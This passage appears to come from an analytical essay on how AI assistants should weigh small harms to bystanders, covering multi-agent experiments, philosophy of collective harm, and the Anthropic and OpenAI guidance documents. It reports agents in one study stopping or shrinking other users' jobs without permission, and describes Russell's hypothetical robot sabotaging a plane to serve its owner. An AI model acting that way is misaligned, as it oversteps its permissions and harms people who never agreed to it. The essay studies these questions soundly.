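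Johnson also reports that some agents in that population "won" 84 per cent of the time while the system was failing. But the scoring counts holding back during an overload as a win. Since fewer than 9 per cent of rounds had no overload, most of those wins must have gone to agents that held back and got nothing.

Johnson cites *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) as evidence about larger models. With four agents and room for two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku in 53.8 per cent. Agents that decided by flipping a fair coin would overload it in 31 per cent. But the runs also differed in other ways, including how much randomness the researchers added and what personalities they gave the agents. Mori and Johnson accept that these differences may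 explain part of the gap.

In groups of three agents sharing a resource with room for one, agents described as optimistic overloaded it 89 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for agents described as cautious. But caution could also leave an agent without the resource. About a quarter of the agents across all the experiments rarely made a request, and their longest stretch without the resource averaged 73.5 rounds. Three of them went a hundred rounds without getting it. A user whose assistant always gives way could end up with nothing, especially if other people's assistants don't give way.

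The other experiments gave mixed results. The larger models in GovSim generally lasted longer than the small ones. Reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini in the two-road experiment, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 also reasoned before choosing a server, and both still sent everyone to A.

### One agent for each user or one for everyone

In the games described so far, each agent picks from a short list of options. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) uses tasks closer to office work. Its 77 scenarios cover a shared computing budget, a queue of software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group bookings and food orders. It compares a team, in which each user has a separate agent, with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everybody. It tests up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol.

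In the budget scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers want more computing than the budget covers. The coordinator running on Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value. A team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent when they could send each other messages and 7 per cent when they couldn't. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse in all three setups, with 32, 12 and 2 per cent respectively.

As teams with messaging grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Adding a lead agent instructed to put the most valuable work first helped teams of every size. With four and eight users, teams with a lead agent outperformed the coordinator.

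GPT and Qwen agents went to the other extreme, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Stopping a minor job to make room for an urgent one may well be right for the group, but the job's owner might reasonably expect to be asked. Another AI model judged whether an agent had permission, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's.

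At the clinic, an urgent patient can be seen in time only if someone moves a routine patient to another slot. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded 57 per cent of the time and the coordinator 93 per cent. Opus 5 teams that failed an urgent patient had usually offered that patient a later day instead of moving anyone. They may have been trying to protect the routine patient, who could have waited.

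Better instructions fixed most of this. The researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, use relevant information from other callers, and book before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, well above the ordinary coordinator's 84.3 per cent.

In the group orders, a considerate plan could easily fail. One user might ask for just a side dish, or offer to pay more so that others could pay less. The coordinator respected such requests about twice as often as teams did. In nearly every team run that reached a final order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But when that agent placed the order, it could see the message in only 47 to 67 per cent of these runs.

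The researchers then reran the failed cases with a check that stopped an agent from ordering until it had read its messages. This fixed 73 per cent of the Opus 5 failures, while rerunning them without the check fixed 46 per cent. The check only informed the agents of the others' preferences and did nothing to make them more considerate.

A single coordinator is practical for a laboratory or a group of friends, but much harder to arrange for strangers on a motorway, who use rival assistants and may not want to share their plans.

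### People outside the game

These experiments can't show how often deployed assistants will jam a road or drain a reserve. Real users leave home at different times from different places, so their assistants often get different information, which should spread out their choices. But millions of assistants could read the same traffic report, and the largest group in these experiments, a team at the clinic, had 52 agents. The results also vary by date. In the server study, the share of Luna agents that chose A before seeing the record of success ranged from 27 to 52 per cent on different dates, with identical prompts.

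A more basic limit is that the games contain almost no bystanders. Every fisher and driver makes choices in the game, and every researcher with a job to run has an agent. The clinic's routine patients are the closest to bystanders, but finding them another slot is part of the agents' task. An assistant that shares a budget sensibly with other assistants might still file a bug report without any regard for the maintainer who has to read it.

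Some tests measure whether a model recognizes harm to people other than its user. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 2,902 harmful requests, each paired with a short video of what a person wearing smart glasses might see. The person at risk could be the wearer, someone in view or someone elsewhere. One Qwen model gave unsafe help about 87 per cent of the time, and two Gemini models did so 46 and 58 per cent of the time.

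The researchers also asked each model what the user intended, whether it could hurt anyone, and if so whom and how. Models often identified the harm correctly even though they had helped with the request. An assistant that notices a cost to a bystander therefore won't necessarily act on it. But all the requests were harmful, and asking a model who might get hurt prompts it to look for a victim, so the test can't show whether the model would have thought of one without being asked.

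*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) finds that models mostly still pick out the morally relevant features of a case when it contains distracting details. But those cases clearly raise a moral question, while a request to book a table or slow down for a look seems to raise none.

No published test appears to measure whether an assistant, given an ordinary request and no hint, notices a small burden on people who aren't its users. Researchers could test this by making the same request twice, once with the user's car on an empty road and once with a long queue behind it. An assistant that noticed the other drivers would respond differently the second time, while one that mentioned them both times might only have learned to add a warning.

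## Tiny harms and replies given to many people

If an assistant grants a request that leaves nobody noticeably worse off, it is hard to say what is wrong with doing so, even if granting a million such requests does serious damage. Philosophers call such damage a collective harm, a serious harm made up of many acts that each seem to make little or no difference. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, describes the usual excuse as the inefficacy argument, on which one act won't change the outcome, so the outcome gives nobody a reason to refrain.

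### The torturers and the Sunday drive

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit used an imaginary case to test the excuse that an act isn't wrong if it harms no one noticeably. A thousand torturers have one victim each, and each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes the pain noticeably worse, but together they cause agony. Then the torturers change their method. Each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers, and thinks each acts just as wrongly as he did before.

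Why each torturer acts wrongly depends on whether pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. If it can, each torturer slightly increases the pain of a thousand people, and the increases add up to as much suffering as he once inflicted on one person. If it can't, no torturer harms anyone by himself, and each acts wrongly because he knowingly joins a group that does. Parfit believed that pain can get worse unnoticeably, but he preferred to base his argument on the harm the group does because fewer people would dispute it.

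The two explanations can lead to different answers when only one torturer turns up for work. His victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as 500 turns of the switch would cause, and he adds one turn by pressing his button. He affects them just as he would on any other day, but he isn't acting as part of a group. Parfit was inclined to think the man still acts wrongly, and admitted that many people disagreed. If they are right, whether a request is wrong may depend on how many other people are making it.

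Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, applies the inefficacy argument to driving a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. He argues that climate change would be just as bad if he stayed at home. He considers moral principles that might oblige him to stay there and finds none he can defend, though he allows that staying at home might still be better. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) restate the claim in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* and limit it to "reasonable amounts" of greenhouse gases.

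### One chance in N

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, replies that an act which probably changes nothing may still carry a small risk of changing a lot. His main example is buying a factory-farmed chicken from a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 each time he has sold 25. Most purchases make no difference, but a customer who doesn't know the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. On average, a purchase therefore causes one chicken's suffering, just as it would if the butcher replaced each bird separately. Kagan assumes that this suffering is greater than the eater's enjoyment of the meal.

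In general, if every Nth request triggers a harm H, one request has a 1/N chance of triggering it, and its expected harm is

(1/N) × H = H/N.

Suppose a small museum's web host charges it an extra $50 for each full 10,000 requests from assistants in a month. A user who asks when the museum opens has a 1 in 10,000 chance of adding $50 to its bill, so the expected cost of her request is half a cent. Her request is acceptable under the same reasoning that makes Kagan's chicken dinner wrong, because the answer is surely worth more than half a cent to her.

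A customer's purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, in which case any one of the buyers could have spared 25 chickens by not buying. Kagan points out that if 67 people buy a chicken that day, even the 25th customer makes no difference, because without her the next customer would have been the 25th. Someone who has no idea of the total still has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference. Kagan accepts that a customer who knows there will be exactly 66 other buyers does no harm by becoming the 67th.

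The Harmless Torturers case seems harder to deal with, since Parfit stipulates that no single button press makes a noticeable difference. Kagan argues that this is impossible. Suppose someone asks the victim after each press whether he is in pain. He says no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer must change at some press, and Kagan thinks he must have felt a difference there. But discomfort may shade into pain so gradually that for a while either answer would be reasonable, and the victim might switch answers without feeling anything new.

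Nye's *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?* describes the same approach to environmental damage, in which people should avoid acts whose small risks of great harm outweigh their expected benefits. On this view, the Sunday driver can't excuse his trip merely by saying it will probably make no difference.

### Slack

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that 1/N is often the wrong probability. He imagines a man who prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. One more sale could in theory trigger the extra 5,000, but a customer who knows the sales history can be almost certain that hers won't. The expected number of extra shirts printed because of her purchase is therefore close to zero, whereas by Kagan's reasoning it would be about one.

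Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar slack. Shops sell off meat that has passed its date, and many ranchers raise as many cattle as they can afford to feed, almost regardless of small changes in price. The distance from the current total to the next threshold matters most, and people often know something about it.

If the museum never gets more than 6,000 requests a month from assistants, one more has practically no chance of triggering the $50 charge. But information about the monthly total can also raise the estimate. If the total always falls between 9,500 and 10,500, with every number in that range equally likely, one more request has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the charge. Its expected cost is then five cents, ten times the average.

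Estimates of the harm from a single drive can have the same problem. One method multiplies the drive's share of all emissions by the total harm from climate change. Gesang, in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, objects that this isn't a calculation of expected harm, because it ignores how probable the effects are.

Slack protects people only if the supplier doesn't replenish it as demand rises. Suppose the T-shirt printer printed 5,000 more shirts each month than he had sold the month before. He would still have thousands left over, but every sale would add one shirt to the next print run, as Kagan's reasoning predicts. Budolfson's objection therefore depends on how a particular business or public service plans, and an assistant would need to know this before assuming that its request harms no one.

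### Helping without making the difference

Budolfson concludes that in many of these cases expected harm can't explain why people should hold back, even when everyone agrees that the total harm is terrible. Julia Nefsky has looked for a different explanation. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, introduces the puzzle as the problem of collective impact. Elsewhere she argues that an act can help bring about a result without making the difference to whether it happens, as long as the act isn't superfluous. An act isn't superfluous if, when someone does it, the result might still fail to come about partly because too few people act that way.

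In another of Parfit's cases, a thousand men lie in the desert, desperately thirsty, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will be shared among the men. One pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he may not notice. As long as the cart might leave half empty, anyone who adds a pint can help relieve the men's thirst. Once the cart is full, another pint spills, and Parfit agrees that nobody has a reason to add it.

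By the same reasoning, someone who decides not to send a hopeless complaint to a tribunal can help shorten the wait for others, even if no hearing happens sooner because of her. But reasons to help vary in strength. Walsh, writing about collective impact, accepts that individuals can contribute in Nefsky's sense but denies that this obliges them to change their behaviour, and places the responsibility on the group. An assistant also has to weigh the help against what its user would lose, so it needs some idea of how much one act helps, which is hard to determine in these cases.

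### Two seconds each

Most of this puzzle does not arise in a saturated motorway queue, because the lane has no slack to absorb a two-second gap. If the passenger had not asked her car to slow down, a thousand people would have passed the crash two seconds sooner.

Parfit uses the same figures in his Commuter's Dilemma. Someone who drives to work instead of taking the bus might delay a hundred people by 20 seconds each, or a thousand people by 2 seconds each. Either way the total is 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes, and Parfit thinks it is a mistake to ignore the loss just because each person's share is trivial.

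A two-second delay may well make no difference to most of the drivers, but it could make a few of them miss a train. Suppose all thousand are heading for a station where a train leaves every 20 minutes, and they arrive at random times. Two seconds is 1/600 of 20 minutes, so each driver has a 1 in 600 chance of missing a train because of the delay and waiting 20 minutes for the next. The expected loss is two seconds each, or 2,000 seconds in total. One or two people will probably lose 20 minutes, and the rest will lose nothing. Drivers who leave home early would miss fewer trains, but they give up that extra time every morning.

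People can still disagree about whether 33 minutes spread over a thousand drivers is as bad as 33 minutes taken from one, since none of the thousand has much to complain about. Parfit thinks complaints are a poor guide to wrongdoing now that one person can slightly affect thousands of others. He thinks they were a fair guide in small communities, where anyone who did a lot of harm had to harm somebody in particular.

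### A thousand users with the same request

The passenger makes her request once, but an assistant may answer thousands like it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave. It says that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the best way to respond to all of them.

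One example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. If a thousand users asked this, a few might want to hurt someone, but most would probably be curious or trying to stay safe. The information is also easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. It should be more hesitant if the message asks for step-by-step instructions for making the gas.

That passage is about misuse, where most users do no harm and a few might do a lot, whereas with a shared resource nearly every user does a little harm. The exercise can still support an argument about such requests. One model answers many people, and its copies respond to similar requests in similar ways, so deciding how to answer one such request amounts to deciding how to answer them all. The model should therefore consider the total harm, which may be serious even if one user's share is too small to notice.

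This would be a good reply to the inefficacy argument. When Parfit appeals to what the torturers do together, he assumes each knows that enough of the others will act the same way. Someone deciding whether to take a Sunday drive can only guess what other drivers will do, but a copy of a widely used model has better evidence, because many of the others are copies of the same model.

Every copy of Claude loads the same unchanging model file, according to Jason Clinton of Anthropic (quoted in Willison 2024). The copies' replies can still vary, because models usually choose their words partly at random and users' conversations differ. But in experiments, copies of a model have often made the same choice even when they would have done better by making different choices from one another.

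It is less clear that one copy of a model decides for the rest. The Windows on Theory blog post *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026) notes that copies share no memory and that many handle a small task without knowing what it is for. A copy can't tell how many others have received the same request that day. Its reply doesn't cause theirs either, because all the replies result from the same training. Philosophers disagree about whether someone in that position should choose as if choosing for all the copies.

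The developer, however, does choose for all of them, because when Anthropic changes how it trains Claude, it changes thousands of replies at once. Askell and colleagues also note that the company can see patterns across many conversations that may not be visible in a single one. The argument therefore applies more directly to the developer than to a copy answering one message.

#### Part of the market

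Each developer serves only some users. Suppose 1,000 cars pass a crash in a saturated lane, and 100 passengers, spread evenly along the queue, each want their car to open a two-second gap. An average gap delays 500 cars, causing other people a total delay of 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. All 100 gaps together cause about 28 hours of delay. A company that made a fifth of those 100 cars could prevent between five and six hours of delay by refusing, and would disappoint only a fifth of the passengers. A small share doesn't justify granting the requests in this case, because the average delay per request is 17 minutes whatever the company's share.

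The excuse is stronger when refusing would only send users elsewhere. A petrol station sells fuel for thousands of Sunday drives, but any drivers it turned away could fill up down the road. Likewise, if an assistant won't draft a hopeless complaint, the user may ask another assistant, and the tribunal will receive it anyway. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to consider how much difference its help makes, for instance when the information is freely available. The excuse is weaker for the gap in the queue, because a passenger can't switch cars on the motorway.

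#### Users who decide for themselves

Few people would hold the owner of a petrol station as responsible for his customers' trips as if he had driven the miles himself. Each customer had her own reasons for going. The hundred passengers are also separate people, and one of them may be asking because she thinks she recognizes her brother's car. An assistant that treats her simply as one of a hundred sightseers will misjudge her case.

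A policy can allow for such differences. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message in a given context, so what the assistant knows about the user and her situation should narrow the group. If a car's sensors show an empty road behind it, the relevant comparison is with other cars on empty roads, and the car can slow down. The passenger who mentions her brother belongs in a much smaller group than the passengers who just want to look.

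#### A thousand benefits

A thousand requests also bring a thousand benefits. As long as harms and benefits grow in proportion, multiplying both by a hundred or a thousand can't change which is larger. If one look is worth more than the 17 minutes other drivers lose to it, a hundred looks are worth more than the 28 hours they lose. If it is worth less, the assistant already had a reason to refuse the first request. Counting many requests together only makes it harder to treat the harm as zero while counting the benefit in full.

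Looking at the total can change the conclusion when costs rise unevenly. If the museum gets 6,000 requests a month from assistants, it can take another 3,000 without paying more. But if a popular assistant starts sending it 5,000 more, the total passes 10,000 and the museum owes $50, or one cent for each new request. The assistant's replies are probably still worth that, although the museum pays and the users benefit. If the extra requests instead crashed the site for everyone, they might well do more harm than good, even though almost any one of them would have been harmless alone.

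Benefits can also shrink as more people make the same request. A user who sends forty job applications instead of ten may greatly improve her chances if nobody else does the same. If every applicant does it, recruiters have four times as many applications to read but no more jobs to fill. An assistant that considered only its own user would see a large benefit every time, but if it considered a thousand such users together, it would see that much of each one's gain comes from reducing the others' chances.

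The best policy may also treat identical requests differently. The museum can handle 4,000 of the 5,000 new requests at no extra cost, so refusing them all would waste capacity. If the assistant answered the other 1,000 from a saved copy of the page, the museum wouldn't have to pay the $50. A single copy of the model can't arrange this because it has no record of how often the others have visited, but the company that runs them could keep count.

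## Whose interests an assistant should serve

A company that counts its assistant's visits to the museum still has to decide how much the $50 cost to the museum matters, since the museum isn't its customer. Four kinds of assistant would treat such a cost differently. A loyal assistant does whatever its user wants within the law. A considerate assistant puts its user first but gives bystanders some weight. An impartial assistant counts everyone's interests equally. A role-based assistant follows the norms of the job it is doing, as a good taxi driver or librarian would.

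The loyal, considerate and impartial assistants differ by a single number. Suppose a request is worth b to the user and costs bystanders e in total, and let w be how heavily the assistant counts a dollar lost by a bystander against a dollar gained by its user. It grants the request if

b > w × e.

A loyal assistant gives bystanders' costs a weight, w, of 0, an impartial one gives them a weight of 1, and a considerate one chooses a weight in between. When the passenger's car slowed beside the crash so she could look, it opened a two-second gap that cost the drivers behind her about $11. If the look is worth $4 to her, a loyal car slows down and an impartial car doesn't. A considerate car slows down only if w is below 4/11, or about 0.36.

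On an empty road, e is zero, so all three cars slow down. They would also slow down for a passenger who thinks she recognizes her brother's car and would pay $50 for a closer look. The cars behave differently only when a request costs other people more than it is worth to the user.

### Russell's robots

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot called Robbie that is loyal to its owner, Harriet. Her anniversary dinner falls on the same evening as a meeting with the secretary-general, so Robbie arranges a computer fault that delays the secretary-general's plane. A loyal assistant that kept within the law wouldn't do this. But Russell thinks that if Harriet didn't care about other people, a loyal robot would also behave badly in legal ways. It would push in at the supermarket checkout whenever it could and walk past someone having a heart attack so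 that Harriet's ice cream didn't melt.

Russell doubts that the law could keep up with such robots. Making Harriet pay for any harm Robbie does would give Robbie a reason to hide it, and legislators would have to keep passing new laws as robots found gaps in the old ones. People don't exploit most of these gaps because they understand the principle behind a law or aren't clever enough to spot the gap. This worry is serious for a very capable robot that plans for itself. It applies less to a car that slows down because its passenger asked, since the car isn't looking for loopholes and everyone behind can see what it is doing.

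A loyal assistant also does less harm when its user cares about other people. Russell represents this with a caring factor, which measures how much one person's wellbeing adds to another's satisfaction. If the passenger cares half as much about the strangers behind her as about herself, their $11 loss counts as $5.50 to her. That is more than the $4 the look is worth to her, so she wouldn't want the look if she knew about the queue, and a loyal car would tell her about it. A loyal car treats other drivers worse than a considerate car does only when its passenger knows about the queue and gives their losses less weight than the considerate car would.

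Russell also describes an impartial robot that few people would buy. When Harriet comes home hungry after a long day and asks for dinner, the robot replies that people in South Sudan need help more urgently, so it is leaving and she should cook for herself.

But an assistant could weigh everyone's interests equally when deciding whether to grant a request, without also searching the world for the best use of its time. An impartial car would refuse to hold up a queue for a look worth $4 to its passenger, but it would still take her home instead of driving off to offer lifts to the sick. Its owner would find it strict but not useless. It would refuse her any pleasure that burdened other people even slightly more than it benefited her, a higher standard than most people apply to themselves.

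A considerate assistant avoids both extremes, but the idea of consideration doesn't determine whether w, the weight on bystanders' interests, should be 0.3 or 0.4, and the answer in the crash case depends on that figure. Many considerate choices don't require an exact figure, though. If the car can give its passenger an equally good view by waiting until nobody is close behind, waiting is the better choice for any w above zero.

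### The norms of a job

Anyone shopping for someone else knows not to push in at the checkout, but adding up gains and losses doesn't explain what is wrong with it. Suppose each customer takes two minutes. If a robot shopping for Harriet pushes in ahead of ten people, it saves her 20 minutes and makes each of them wait two minutes longer, so the total wait stays the same. An impartial assistant would have no reason to object, and a considerate one would push in at every opportunity, because it gives Harriet's time more weight than theirs.

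Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should follow standards of this sort. They think preferences are a poor substitute for values, because a ranking of what people want leaves out their reasons for wanting it, and some values can't be compared on one scale. The usual theory of rational choice also doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. They would therefore align an AI system with standards appropriate to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. On the motorway, that would include the drivers behind.

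A role-based car might behave like a good taxi driver, who would slow down for a curious passenger on an empty road but apologize and decline in heavy traffic. A driverless bus would keep going in both cases, because its other passengers rely on the timetable.

Some professions already have rules that protect shared resources. American lawyers serve their clients, but Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires them to certify that a court filing has a legal basis and isn't meant to cause needless delay. People who represent themselves must certify the same things. An assistant that drafts complaints could adopt this norm and decline to write one with no legal basis. That would save the court some time without requiring the assistant to estimate how much longer other people would wait.

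However, many jobs have no suitable norm, or a bad one. Human drivers slow down to look at a crash, and plenty of taxi drivers double-park. A role-based assistant should follow standards that people would agree to, which may differ from common practice. But to agree on a standard for the motorway, people would have to decide how much delay a look can justify, a question the considerate assistant couldn't answer either. Negotiation at least lets the people who would be delayed help decide.

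Older norms also developed around people working at human speed. A travel agent who calls twelve hotels for a client is being thorough, and nobody needed a rule about how many hotels an agent could call in a minute. An assistant that copies the travel agent's norms will therefore have no such limit. A general-purpose assistant may also act as a travel agent, a lawyer and a bug reporter within the same hour.

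### Loyalty in the law of agency

The law of agency covers people who act on someone else's behalf, such as brokers and employees. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, requires an agent to act loyally for the benefit of the person she represents, called the principal, and to follow the principal's lawful instructions. An agent has no general duty to advance anyone else's interests.

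Acting for someone else does not excuse harming people, though. A chauffeur who carelessly hits a cyclist is personally liable, even if his employer told him to hurry, and the employer will usually be liable too. An agent must also make a reasonable effort to pass on facts the principal would want to know. If the passenger would want to know about the queue, a human chauffeur who notices it should mention it.

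Drivers who only lose time generally have no legal claim. In *Petitions of Kinsman Transit Co.* (1968), a federal appeals court considered losses that followed when drifting ships brought down a bridge in Buffalo and blocked the river. The judges compared the case to a careless driver who causes a crash in a New York tunnel at rush hour. They wrote that the driver must compensate the people he injures, but doubted that he would owe anything to a worker who clocked in an hour late. If a careless driver owes nothing for an hour's delay, a person whose lawful request delays others by two seconds surely owes them nothing either.

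Traffic law sets some limits. California forbids driving so slowly that it impedes normal traffic, unless safety requires it, so a loyal car there would refuse to crawl along an open motorway. Leaving a slightly longer gap in a slow-moving queue would hardly count as impeding traffic.

These duties apply to assistants only by analogy. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent. The appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity similarly concluded that the user, not her assistant, was visiting the store.

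Agency law comes close to describing a loyal assistant, but it works as well as it does partly because human agents aren't purely loyal. A chauffeur may have no legal duty to the people honking behind him but still speed up out of embarrassment. The law doesn't need to cover such matters because manners do. An AI system has such restraint only if its developer trains it to, so one trained to follow only an agent's legal duties would serve its user more single-mindedly than a human agent would.

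### Anthropic's contractor

Anthropic's constitution for Claude mostly describes a considerate assistant. When a user's wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing, Askell and colleagues want Claude to act like a contractor who builds what clients ask for without breaking the safety codes that protect others. This comparison leaves a lot open, because a contractor who obeys every code may still block half the pavement with a skip for a month, and no safety code covers a two-second gap. In the sentence that makes the comparison, Askell and colleagues also tell Claude to act in whatever way is "most beneficial", which by itself would suggest an impartial assistant.

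The constitution also lists factors that affect how much weight a possible harm deserves, including how likely and severe it is, whether it can be undone, how many people it affects, whether they consented, how vulnerable they are, and whether Claude causes it directly. In a saturated queue, most of these count against slowing down. The delay is practically certain, the car causes it directly, and it falls on a thousand people who never agreed to it. But each of them loses only two seconds, so the harm is extremely mild.

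Askell and colleagues give no numbers for combining these factors. They ask Claude to avoid responsibility for actions whose risks "clearly" outweigh the benefits, and $11 of delay may not clearly outweigh a $4 look when both figures are guesses. They also say that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, and they list moralizing among the things people generally find disrespectful, so a car that lectured its passenger about her curiosity would go against the constitution even if it was right about the traffic.

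Claude's constitution makes a distinction that helps with other shared resources: Claude should be more careful about harm it causes directly than about harm other people freely choose to cause with its help. A locksmith who breaks into a house does something worse than one who teaches lockpicking to a student who later breaks into one. By this standard, an assistant that sends forty job applications itself bears more responsibility for the recruiters' time than one that drafts them and lets the user decide which to send.

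Claude should also meet a higher standard when it acts on its own judgement than when it follows a user's instructions. For example, if a user asks which hotels allow dogs and Claude opens three hundred web pages to find out, the user's request is a weak defence, because Claude chose how many pages to open.

An assistant can be considerate towards bystanders without taking their side. When Claude negotiates for a user, Askell and colleagues want it to be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. A car's assistant that followed this example would take account of the drivers behind but wouldn't keep arguing on their behalf.

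### OpenAI's rules on goals and side effects

OpenAI starts much closer to loyalty. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". Under the heading "No other objectives", the Model Spec forbids the assistant to adopt goals beyond those its instructions entail, including acting as an enforcer of morality. The assistant must not try directly to benefit humanity unless told to. A self-driving car that followed these rules couldn't adopt the goal of reducing traffic and refuse a passenger for that reason.

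Yet the same document also has a rule that the assistant should minimize side effects and prefer approaches that are "minimally disruptive" to users and non-users alike. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that the company added this rule in September 2025, when it was writing principles for agents that act in the world. The two rules are compatible if one governs the assistant's goals and the other governs its methods. The passenger chooses the goal, which is to see the crash, and the car chooses the least disruptive way to achieve it. It might wait for a gap in the traffic or offer her a recording. If she insists on slowing down and the cars behind stretch back for a mile, the rule about methods can do little to limit the disruption.

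OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Care includes attending to the circumstances of people affected and following the relevant social and professional norms, which brings the Spec closer to describing a role-based assistant. OpenAI also expanded its guidance on side effects.

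But it lowered the rank of that guidance. In the 2025 version, the section on side effects was at root level, so no user or developer could override it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that it is now mostly a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. According to Claude Opus, an AI model he consulted, this changed nothing in practice, given what users could already do. Mowshowitz still regretted the change.

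Suppose a passenger in a car that runs on an OpenAI model says she knows about the queue behind her and wants to slow down anyway. That looks like an explicit override, so the car should probably slow down. The carmaker could instruct the model otherwise, because a developer's instructions outrank a user's. Under the Spec, the carmaker can therefore decide how much weight to give the drivers behind, within OpenAI's limits.

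The new version gives more guidance on a passenger who hasn't noticed the queue. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI asks the model to consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences" and, where appropriate, to raise them. The model must not treat its prediction of the user's decision as her actual decision. The car may therefore mention the queue, but it shouldn't assume she would be sorry and drive on without telling her.

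Neither Anthropic's January 2026 constitution nor OpenAI's October 2025 Spec discusses congestion, and published accounts of the Spec's 2026 revision don't mention it. Applying these documents to a traffic queue therefore means extending rules written for other problems. The models also may not follow the rules reliably. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that measure how closely the models follow it.

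The two companies' rules may well lead to the same answer for an informed passenger who insists, since neither treats a two-second delay as a serious harm. The rules differ more in who makes the judgement, because Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the harm, while OpenAI leaves more of the decision to the user and the developer.

### The good citizen

Tom Davidson and William MacAskill want assistants to go further and actively help people other than their users. Their March 2026 essay for Forethought, *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, gives the example of a lorry driver who sees a crash and pulls over to help, although it will delay his journey. He may also delay other drivers, but hardly any of them would blame him.

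Davidson and MacAskill call for AI assistants to go beyond refusing to do harm and have "proactive prosocial drives", tendencies to help people other than the user, even when doing so slightly disadvantages the user. A planning assistant with these drives would point out that a proposed housing development might flood, even if nobody had asked. A financial assistant would mention that a client could leave money to charity. Davidson and MacAskill want AI systems to sometimes notice a chance to do good and take it, without secretly treating every task as a means to a better world.

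Their main argument is that small tendencies will add up as AI systems run research organizations and advise governments. They hope that public-spirited AI could reduce the risks of war, biological weapons and extreme concentrations of power. They also offer two arguments they consider weaker. A model trained only to obey might take on the personality of a sociopath, because most other characters in its training data have some wish to help others. A model that cares about making AI safe might also be better at safety research.

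The same argument applies to small burdens on shared resources. When reporting a flaw in curl, a good-citizen assistant would include a program that triggers the flaw, even if the user hadn't asked for one. A good-citizen car might suggest leaving twenty minutes later to miss the worst of the traffic, which would also help its passenger. Maintaining speed past a crash requires less than good citizenship, since the car only has to avoid lengthening the queue.

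#### Whose idea of good

One objection is that such tendencies would give AI companies too much influence. A company could train its own values into a product that millions of people use, or have its assistant nudge people towards the company's view of regulation and present this as serving the public. Forethought proposes that companies stick to uncontroversial tendencies. For example, an assistant shouldn't look for chances to expand or restrict access to abortion. Forethought also proposes that companies publish what they have trained their models to do and make this as easy as possible to check.

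Davidson and MacAskill suggest finding out what is uncontroversial by asking what all users together would want from AI models in every situation, including when someone else is using them. They expect people to favour gentle steering towards actions that benefit everyone. This resembles Schelling's imagined vote on a rule against slowing down to look at crashes.

A reader who commented on the essay argues that no social drive is uncontroversial, because every such drive is an ethical constraint and all ethical constraints are controversial. Choosing the right ones, in the reader's view, is therefore just the alignment problem again. That is too sweeping, since hardly anyone would object to an assistant that checks whether a bug is already on the public list before reporting it. But people who agree that cars shouldn't hold up traffic needlessly may disagree about whether a car should wait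 twenty seconds for a grieving passenger. A poll of users would also leave out bystanders who don't use assistants, although they bear some of the burden.

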